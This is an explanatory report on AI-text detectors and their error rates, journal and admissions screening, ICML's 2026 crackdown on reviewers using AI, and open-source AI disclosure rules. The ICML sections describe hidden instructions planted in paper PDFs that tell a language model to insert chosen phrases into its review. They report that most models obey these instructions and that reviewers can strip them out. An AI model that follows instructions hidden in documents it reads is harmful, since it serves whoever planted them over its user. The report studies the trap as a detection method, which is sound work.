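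The detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before October 2022. Because these abstracts predate ChatGPT, the flags count as false positives, a rate of 0.22%. Only seven of the abstracts scored 0.9 or more on the detector's scale from 0 to 1. Applying the 0.22% rate to the 2024 abstracts gives the number of false positives to expect among that year's flags.

| Text | False positive rate before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2024 | False alarms to expect in 2024 |
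|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) | About 26 |
| Methods sections | 0.07% | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) | About 8 |
| Reviewer comments | 0.03% | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) | About 2 |

So roughly one in 100 flagged abstracts was a false alarm, as long as the detector flagged unaided writing at the same rate in 2024 as in 2021. The 26 is slightly too high, because only abstracts written without AI can be false alarms.

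Even a correct flag is little evidence of what the AI did. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that AI had written from text it had translated or edited. AACR treats these uses differently in its rules for annual meeting abstracts. Authors may have AI revise or translate what they wrote, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), but AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require a sentence of disclosure if AI produced new text.

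Tony Alves, a publishing-software executive who attended the congress where Evanko presented the results, reports in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) that fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed using AI. This must mean authors whose abstracts were flagged, since a quarter of all authors would be about as many as the detector flagged. Alves also noticed that many in the audience doubted the detector.

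Editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained flagged text, wherever its authors worked. Alves interprets this as bias against disclosed AI use, but most people who submitted flagged text had disclosed none. Editors may have recognised AI prose and disliked it, or people with weaker papers may have relied on AI more, and the link alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

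### How a detector learns, and what its score means

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built their own detectors using a standard method.

1. They took abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018 and had language models rewrite them.
2. They gave a small language model 3,164 of the originals and one rewrite of each, labelled "human" or "AI", and trained it to tell the two apart. Nobody told it which features to look for.
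3. They had the trained detector score 5,000 other human abstracts from the same journal and set the cutoff so that 1% of these scored above it.

Commercial detectors learn from far more text. Pangram's maker also searches for human texts that the detector mistakes for AI writing and trains it further on them, a method called "hard-negative mining". GPTZero, a competitor, relies partly on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies through a text.

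Raising the cutoff in the last step reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first set a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusations they will tolerate, and then adjust the cutoff to stay under it. A school that expels people for cheating needs a lower cap than a website filtering spam reviews.

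A detector score of 0.9 does not mean that AI wrote 90% of the text. It also does not mean there is a 90% chance that the author broke a rule, because the detector has no information about the rules or how many people break them.

Pangram cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper in which AI rewrote a few sentences in every window could score 100%. When the organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track reran the detector with windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also made the detector less sensitive, and three of ten test papers that ChatGPT had written entirely no longer reached 90%.

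### Why the same flag can mean different things

Suppose an employer runs a detector on texts from 1,000 applicants, 5% of whom used AI (the base rate). The detector flags 90% of AI-written texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 45 of the 50 applicants who used AI and about 48 of the 950 who didn't. More than half of the flagged applicants didn't use AI, even though the detector classifies at least 90% of each group correctly.

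The outcome depends heavily on the base rate and the false positive rate, as the table shows for the same 1,000 applicants and 90% sensitivity.

| Share who used AI | False positive rate | AI users flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 50% | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.22% | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.22% | 450 | 1 | 0.2% |

AACR had a low false positive rate and many AI users, so few of its flags were wrong. An employer with an older detector and mostly honest applicants would be in the situation shown in the top row.

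### The case for modern detectors

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best detectors had false positive rates well below 5%. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and CVs, and had four language models write matching versions. Pangram almost never misclassified medium and long passages, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Free open-source tools did far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a Becker Friedman Institute brief on the same tests, reports that these tools misclassified up to 78% of human texts.

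The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three AI detectors on 495 human-written passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that a model had written from a short, plain prompt. When the model imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages.

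Other tests also found few errors on human text. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), and Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 PNAS abstracts. With no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, so the larger samples, the 5,000 abstracts and AACR's 18,467, are more informative.

These results matter because the companies that sell detectors produce much of the publicity about accuracy and contribute to some of the research. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who wrote Pangram's technical report, also co-wrote *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which uses Pangram to decide which articles AI wrote. As a check, the team ran GPTZero on 1,000 of those articles, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. In 108 of these, Pangram called the article AI-written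 and GPTZero called it human. The independent tests support the companies' claims about unaided human writing, but those claims do not cover every kind of text that editors and employers receive.

### Text that AI has only edited

Most of these tests compare text that a person wrote alone with text that a model wrote, but many authors write a draft and have a model improve it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the content. Pangram had flagged none of the original reviews, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished ones "AI" rather than "mixed". GPTZero labelled 3.4% of them "AI". Grammarly-style corrections did not cause this problem.

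NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all of them had been polished in this permitted way, a 3% error rate would have led to about 2,250 false accusations.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash "refine" 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. They describe this refinement as honest editing that detectors penalize, while dishonest authors escape detection by using software that disguises AI text.

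Their instructions to the model went beyond correcting grammar, however, and asked it to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. The NeurIPS organisers tried several milder uses, such as proofreading and light copyediting, on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none. With a sample that small, a true flag rate of 15% would still produce no flags about one time in five.

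The results can all be right, because "editing" can mean anything from moving a comma to replacing every sentence. Saha and colleagues found that when reviewers upload the paper along with their draft, or forget to tell the model to preserve the content, detectors label the resulting text "AI" significantly more often. An honest reviewer may not realise that the model added a new point. An editor who receives the flag sees only the finished text, and cannot tell whether the model heavily edited the reviewer's ideas or supplied the ideas too.

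### Admissions essays

University admissions offices use essays much as employers use cover letters. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a competitive US master's programme in public policy. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

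They used GPTZero and counted an essay as AI-generated only if the detector labelled it "AI" with high confidence. In 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

The essays from 2020 to 2022 show how often different rules for counting AI use would have led to false accusations. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so very few of that year's applicants could have used it.

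| What counts as AI use, in at least one essay | Applicants wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 1.3–1.8% | 60% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 2.9–4.3% | 72% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

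A judge would want the "mixed" label for partly edited work, but it is by far the least reliable label. Counting "mixed" results as positives raised Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.5% to at least 6%. GPTZero's strictest rule wrongly flagged only 0.1 to 0.3% of single essays, but the risk to each applicant is higher because five essays give the detector five chances to make a mistake.

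AI improved the essays, mostly their grammar, style and clarity, but it does not seem to have helped the people who used it. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. Much of that gap came from other differences between applicants. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, including test scores and grades, Isley and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays. Compared with applicants whose essays were equally good, the typical user lost about 6 points.

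The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty had to come from the readers. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-flagged. Given one flagged and one unflagged essay, they would have picked out the flagged one about 70% of the time, whereas recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter experiment did no better than chance. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of AI use, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Suspicion is a much cruder detector than the software, and applicants never learn that it counted against them. The estimate of the penalty could still be wrong if AI users differed in ways the application files do not record.

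### Non-native writers and a changing style

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that AI detectors were biased against people who wrote English as a second language. Critics still cite the finding, but it is outdated because those detectors were much weaker than today's. Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in the essays from before ChatGPT and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others.

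Non-native writers can still bear more of the risk because they have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing, and detectors flag AI-polished text. At AACR's journals, authors from institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have flagged text. A journal that permits AI translation but questions everyone a detector flags will mostly question the people its exception was meant to help.

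Human writing may also be changing. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but 15% and 9%, respectively, of those from 2023–25. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Most of the writers flagged may have used AI, but some may have picked up its habits by reading it, as speakers seem to have done with words ChatGPT uses often. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary, which people outside the sciences use freely, tended to score higher.

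Every large test of false positives uses text from before ChatGPT, because researchers can be sure that no chatbot was involved. If people now write more like the models, the true rate is higher than 0.22%, and the estimate of 26 false alarms at AACR's journals is too low. Measuring the current rate would require a large group of people to write under supervision.

### New models and old detectors

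Models also change after a company has trained its detector. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on one company's earlier models, then tested them on its next release. The detectors still worked well on most new releases. But one caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one of Meta's models and only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer, which favours different words. Pangram itself missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's.

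Running a separate detector for every model works poorly because the false alarms add up. Each of 23 detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, but together they flagged 12%. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A measured accuracy therefore applies to the versions of the detector and the models tested, and Pangram's maker retired the version in this test within weeks. The failures mostly let AI users through and do not put more innocent people at risk, but they are still unfair, because whether a user gets caught depends partly on their choice of chatbot and their field. Pangram missed 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

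### A medical journal with few AI users

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.ai on all 7,251 research articles, research letters and invited commentaries that *JAMA Network Open*, a US medical journal, published between January 2022 and March 2025. They counted an article as flagged if the detector gave at least an even chance that more than 10% of its text was AI-generated. By this measure, 195 articles (2.7%) were flagged. The monthly share rose from zero to 11.3% over that period, and invited commentaries had the highest rate, 6.7%.

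In the months before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles written without AI, on average, about 70 of the 195 flags would be false, more than a third. At that rate, at most about one in 11 flags would be false in March 2025, when many more authors used AI.

Six of the 195 flagged articles disclosed AI help with the writing. Nine other articles disclosed it but were not flagged, perhaps because AI had changed less than a tenth of the text. Even if 70 flags were false, about 95% of the correctly flagged authors had disclosed nothing, although the journal required them to.

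### What a flag can justify

Detectors are most useful for estimating AI use in a group, because the errors can be corrected for. The flagged share consists of AI users whom the detector caught and other people whom it wrongly flagged. So the true share is roughly

(flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

If the detector's sensitivity is 90%, an estimated 25% of AACR's 2024 abstracts had AI help with the wording. If it is 55%, closer to Pangram's results on rewritten health abstracts, the estimate is 42%. A different method, based on marker words, gives 31% for biomedical abstracts that year. Together, the two methods suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of AACR's abstracts had such help.

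Estimates for different groups are harder to compare. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of its sample of 2025 biomedical papers. AACR's figure for 2024 was higher, at 23%, but AACR counted submissions, and its editors rejected flagged manuscripts more often than others.

A flag from a good detector is reason enough to ask an author how they wrote a paper. An honest author loses little by answering, provided that the editor has not already made up their mind. For 123 submissions with high but not decisive scores, NeurIPS asked for an online version history with one version from before the authors used AI, one from after, and the final text. The authors also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. An author who had kept no drafts could not provide this history,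 so a journal that plans to ask for drafts should say so when it invites submissions.

Editors also have to keep manuscripts confidential while they check them. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, tells them to get the authors' agreement before uploading a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality. NeurIPS got Pangram to commit to keeping none of the papers.

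A sanction needs more evidence, and how much more depends on the rule. If the rule forbids all AI use, as the master's programme's rule did, a strict flag is strong evidence of a breach. At worst, about one in 40 of the applicants whom GPTZero flagged in 2025 would have been innocent. That is still too many to reject people on a flag alone, since GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants.

A flag is much weaker evidence of misconduct where a rule permits AI editing. Suppose a fifth of AACR's correctly flagged authors had used AI only to translate or polish their own text, as a journal might allow. About 570 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts, or one in five, would then have broken no rule. A better detector would remove at most 26 of these, because the rest would contain AI text. Karr and colleagues conclude that scores should count as evidence of misconduct only alongside drafts, disclosures and the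 author's own explanation.

Long documents offer some protection against false flags that short ones lack. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of polished windows, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least half of a 20-window paper is less than one in a billion. Saha and colleagues accept this reasoning for the papers that NeurIPS rejected, but warn that if something in an author's style sets off the detector in one window, it may do so in all of them. NeurIPS normally allowed no appeal for the 178 submissions it rejected outright, so an author with such a style would have had no chance to show that the detector was wrong.

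## Peer reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

A detector's flag can justify asking an author a question, but punishing someone requires evidence closer to proof. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) obtained such evidence by hiding instructions to AI models in the papers it sent to reviewers. It caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

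In peer review, researchers read a colleague's unpublished paper and advise an editor whether to publish it. At the ICML conference, the editors are volunteers called area chairs, and an accepted paper counts for as much as a journal article. ICML had 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 submissions, about one for every 14. An area chair can't study 14 papers closely, so they use a review both for its opinion of the paper and as evidence that an expert has read it.

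### Two rules for one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, and that November its organisers surveyed past reviewers about what to do next. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that roughly 40% strongly preferred a ban and 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some AI. Only 74 people answered, but the split persuaded the organisers that any single rule would alienate many volunteers.

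There were two rules on reviewers' use of AI. The no-AI rule forbade language models at every stage, except those built into tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the limited-AI rule, reviewers could ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the no-AI rule for their paper, and did so for 29% of papers. Half of reviewers said they accepted either rule, 34% preferred limited AI and 16% preferred the ban, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes the conference's organisers. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI was placed under the ban.

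Some reviewers did not consent entirely freely. Anyone whose own paper required reviews without AI had to be willing to review without it too, so a researcher who liked using AI might have accepted the ban for a co-author's sake. Area chairs also recruited another 486 reviewers late, who were not offered a choice about following the ban.

Other venues mostly apply one rule to everyone. Kim and colleagues sort the rules of 2025 and 2026 into four kinds.

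| What reviewers may do with AI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) |
| Correct or clarify their language | *Nature*, *PNAS*, CHI (human-computer interaction) |
| Also get help with concepts or background | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review (language technology) |
| No specific use forbidden, but they must disclose it and answer for the review | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

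Rules of the same kind can differ. CHI bars reviewers from pasting any of the paper into a model, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML checked for breaches of the ban using planted instructions, a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The organisers' blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), describes how they applied it.

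1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both in its review.
3. They searched each review for the two phrases belonging to its paper.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance that the organisers drew any particular pair for a paper is below one in ten billion.

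The chance of a false match is higher than that, because a review may contain several listed phrases by coincidence. If every review contained eight of them, each would have 28 pairs, and the chance that one of those pairs was the right one for the paper would be 28 in 14.4 billion. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000, the same as the organisers' own figure.

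If a detector has an error rate of one in 10,000, that rate applies to each review separately, so over 53,000 reviews it would be expected to flag about five wrongly. Rao and colleagues point out that it could also wrongly flag the same person repeatedly, because it relies on writing style. The phrase check avoids this because a reviewer's style has no effect on which two phrases the organisers drew.

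The strict rule also made the evidence simpler to use. If a review contains both phrases, a model processed the paper and some of its output reached the review. The phrases do not show whether the reviewer also read the paper or formed an opinion of it, but under a total ban that does not matter. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under the limited-AI rule. ICML took no action on those, because the reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model.

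### What the check found

The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those written under the ban. These came from 506 reviewers, between 4 and 5% of those working under the ban. Of these reviewers, 51 had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed those 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. For the rest, it deleted only the flagged reviews.

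The larger penalty depended on a rule that one author of each submission must be nominated as a reviewer. If that author's reviews broke the ban, ICML rejected the submission without further review. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions.

Accounts of the case disagree about how many reviewers the 497 papers belonged to because the organisers first gave the number as 506, then corrected it to 398 in an update of 26 March 2026. The other 108 reviewers broke the same rule but lost no paper because, according to the update, they were not the nominated reviewers of any paper still under consideration.

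### Why 1% is a floor

The check catches someone who uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the review form. It misses a reviewer who rewrites the answer, copies out only part of the paper, or asks a model questions and then writes the review alone. The planted instructions were also publicly known for almost the whole review period, so careful users could remove them.

Models sometimes ignored the instruction, but that explains little of what the check missed. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed it more than 80% of the time. Even if the check missed a fifth of the pasted reviews for this reason, the true number would be about 990 instead of 795.

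Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the decisions, and 22.5% of respondents who had worked under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. Including them, an estimated 26% of reviewers under the ban used one, and ICML's check caught roughly one in six of those who did. These estimates are rough because fewer than one in ten eligible reviewers answered and prize-winning reviewers were overrepresented.

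Kim and colleagues also ran the detector Pangram on a sample of reviews. It rated 52% of the reviews of no-AI papers as human-written. The other 48% include reviews labeled "mixed", the less reliable label, and some may reflect permitted grammar tools. Still, the detector and the survey both suggest a rate many times higher than 1.5%.

The ban had some effect. The organisers randomly assigned a rule to reviewers who had said they would accept either one, and Pangram rated 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the limited-AI rule. Limits on particular uses were harder to follow. Of the reviewers allowed some AI, 36.5% admitted at least one use that the rule forbade, such as having the model suggest criticisms.

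A one-in-six chance of exposure is low, but a reviewer who is exposed can lose a paper that took months to write. That is a heavier penalty than the loss of some standing that exposed authors faced in the earlier comparison of silence and disclosure.

### Objections to the trap

Planting hidden instructions deceives reviewers, or at least sets a trap for them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected to another conference's use of the method, saying that a trap which "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on" (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026). ICML also forbids authors to hide instructions in their own papers, though its rule is aimed at authors who want to manipulate a model into a favourable review.

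The organisers reply that they were protecting trust, since reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". His impression came from the messages he received, but some respondents to the anonymous survey also praised the method. The organisers also say they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the flagged reviews, and they thanked reviewers who had written to accept responsibility.

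Auer's objection is also practical. He sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make the hidden text visible. He rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and withdrew that judgement only after finding the same thing in a second paper.

The penalty also falls on people who broke no rule. A doctoral student can lose a year's work because a co-author pasted a chatbot's answer into a review the student never saw. ICML had given notice of this in its *Peer-review Ethics*, which states that neglecting reviewing duties, including by breaking the AI rules, can lead to the rejection of every paper the reviewer co-wrote, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The notice gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone reliable, but it does not make the loss fair to a junior author with little say in the choice.

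Other critics blame reviewers' workload. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, and many of its reviewers have to serve because they submitted a paper themselves. In the survey, people who admitted inappropriate AI use often mentioned time pressure and "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that reviewers take too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

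The organisers largely agree with their critics on this point. Kim and colleagues recommend limits on submissions and better rewards for reviewing, and suggest that clear guidance and incentives may work better than strict rules that conferences cannot enforce. Overload is a weaker excuse at ICML than elsewhere, though, because most reviewers could have asked for the limited-AI rule. Marie Soulière, who heads editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, thinks the case shows that researchers need clear guidance, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Her point applies more to the limited-AI rule, whose boundaries confused many reviewers, than to a total ban.

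### NeurIPS copies the method

NeurIPS adopted planted instructions for its 2026 conference after Shah shared the method with its organisers. Reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the papers, which are confidential.

The NeurIPS version seems to provide weaker evidence. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own. The phrases that models were told to use included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. If each of two such phrases appeared independently in one unaided review in 100, both would appear in one in 10,000, or about five of the 53,000 reviews in a set the size of the one written under ICML's ban. Using the same phrases everywhere also lets one reviewer who finds them warn all the others. The NeurIPS committee declined to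 discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the check less effective, so the check may rely on more than the phrases.

The method may not keep working in any version. Several respondents to the ICML survey called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can evade it. Rao and colleagues found that one kind of planted phrase, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews, but they tested models from 2025 and earlier. Developers have good reason to make later models ignore instructions hidden in documents, because criminals use them too.

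### AI in reviewing elsewhere

ICLR publishes its reviews and allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it. When authors complained in November 2025 of machine-written reviews, Pangram's maker scanned all the conference's reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the scan rated 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

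Emi's company sells the detector, but the test included ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector rated none of these as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, so it is unlikely that many of the 15,899 were written unaided. The test doesn't show how many reviewers had read the paper, made notes and asked a model to write them up.

Emi argues that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as word the reviews, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If AI had only reworded people's opinions, the scores should have been the same regardless of how much AI text a review contained. But reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient or less willing to look for faults, and the scan cannot rule this out. ICLR also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted false claims or invented references.

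Outside computer science, most of the evidence is self-reported. Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and announced in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers used AI. Another Frontiers article, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the 53% as people who "have tried" AI while reviewing, so the figure doesn't show regular use. Only about 19% used it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. The most common use was writing the report, at 59%, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The 59% must be a share of the reviewers who used AI, since it exceeds 53%.

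Frontiers builds AI into its own publishing process and argues for wider use, so it has an interest in showing that AI is already normal. In a smaller survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, only about a third of 348 researchers said they used AI to support their reviewing (Feetham-Walker, 2025, *How is AI used in peer review?*). Most said they would be uncomfortable if someone used it to assess their own papers. Both surveys count people who have used AI at all, which is one reason their figures are far above the 4.8% of reviewer comments that a detector flagged at AACR's journals in 2024.

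### What an editor loses

A specific, well-argued review used to be hard to write without reading the paper, so it was evidence of the reviewer's attention as well as a source of advice. That evidence was never perfect. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which organisers inserted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws of this kind. AI may therefore help an area chair who wants errors found, but it makes a fluent report weaker evidence that a person weighed the paper's importance.

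Area chairs also lose some of their shortcuts for judging reviews, such as length, because AI makes long reviews easy to write. At ICML, they gave higher quality ratings to longer reviews. Reviews of papers under the limited-AI rule were about 7% longer and rated slightly better, but adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Emi relays, sees a deeper problem, which is that checking whether an AI-written review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

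Several reviews are more useful than one because reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose any reviewer, human or machine, has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it about 6% of the time. If two of them pasted in the same model's answer, the editor would still see three reports but would have only two independent opinions, and the risk would rise to 16%.

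ICML's experiment found no sign that the choice of rule affected which papers were accepted. The organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the limited-AI rule to the ban and accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5% of those they didn't move. Average scores were almost identical. This is reassuring about the rules but is weaker evidence about the effects of AI itself, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In the random comparison of reviewers, signs of AI appeared in 52% of reviews under the ban and 65% under the limited-AI rule. If AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points on the six-point scale, the two groups' average scores would have differed by only 0.04, which is within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.07.

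With openly labelled AI reviews, the editor would at least know whether a person or an AI wrote each report. AAAI, another large AI conference, added such reviews alongside human ones in 2026. In the ICML survey, 54% supported trying something similar, either for every paper or for authors who ask, and 30% were opposed.

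## Open-source software: rules on declaring AI use

Many maintainers of open-source software check strangers' code without pay, as peer reviewers do with colleagues' papers. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code. An outsider who wants to fix a bug edits a copy of the project, then asks the maintainers to merge the changes by sending a pull request that describes what the changes do and why. A maintainer reads the request, asks questions, and merges or closes it. Most of this happens in public on GitHub.

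A good pull request used to take hours, because the author had to find the right place in unfamiliar code, reproduce the bug and test the fix. A careful pull request was therefore evidence that its author understood the problem, and the author's effort helped make up for the time the maintainer spent reading it. Coding agents, AI programs that can carry out a whole programming task, can now produce a similar pull request from a short request.

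Employers use the same evidence. A programmer's GitHub profile lists public contributions, and a merged pull request in a well-known project shows that a stranger with no stake in the applicant's career accepted the code. The discussion is usually public, so an employer can read how the applicant responded to criticism. If an agent wrote the code, the merged change still shows that the code was acceptable, but much less about what the applicant can do.

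### The cost of checking

AI has reduced the work of writing proposals far more than the work of checking them. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, who observed that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". It also describes a 19,000-line pull request that a senior member of the Node.js project generated with Claude Code. At 300 lines an hour, reading that pull request once would take 63 hours, however skilled or honest its author. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

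The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security holes in January 2026. Since 2019 they had paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed holes. They ended the payments after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%, according to Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*. If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find a valid one rose from less than seven hours to more than twenty. Curl's maintainer blamed AI-generated reports, but also poorer reports written by people.

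### What 281 policies require

Many projects have responded with written rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

For code, 83.3% of these policies permit or encourage AI and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions, and 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it. Disclosure is required by 48.8% of the policies and explicitly optional in 4.6%, and the rest don't mention it.

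These are shares of policies, not of projects. The search found no AI policy for about 88% of the 2,000 popular projects, so their contributors have to guess whether to declare AI use. The rules are also very new. Of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers created 84 in 2026, and they have already revised about half of the 92.

Individual projects ask for very different things.

| Project | What contributors must do about AI |
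|---|---|
| Zig, a programming language | Submit no AI-generated code or prose |
| Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | Declare AI use in the pull request |
| Apache Kafka, which handles streams of data | Add a line such as "Co-Authored-By" or "Generated-by" to the commit message |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model, and never "Co-authored-by" |
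| requests, a Python library | Remove any line that names AI as co-author, and take ownership of all the code |
| ClickHouse, a database | Nothing, although they may mention it |

A programmer who is used to Kafka's rule on disclosing AI use could break the rules of RustPython or requests by disclosing it the same way there. The Linux kernel's maintainers recently dropped their requirement to name the AI model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

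Projects also disagree about how much AI use contributors should declare. Some ask about any use, while others ask only about "significant" or "substantial" use and leave contributors to interpret the word. Godot, a tool for building games, presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Its maintainers admit that the last two are hard to separate and promise not to punish anyone over the distinction.

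### What a declaration is for

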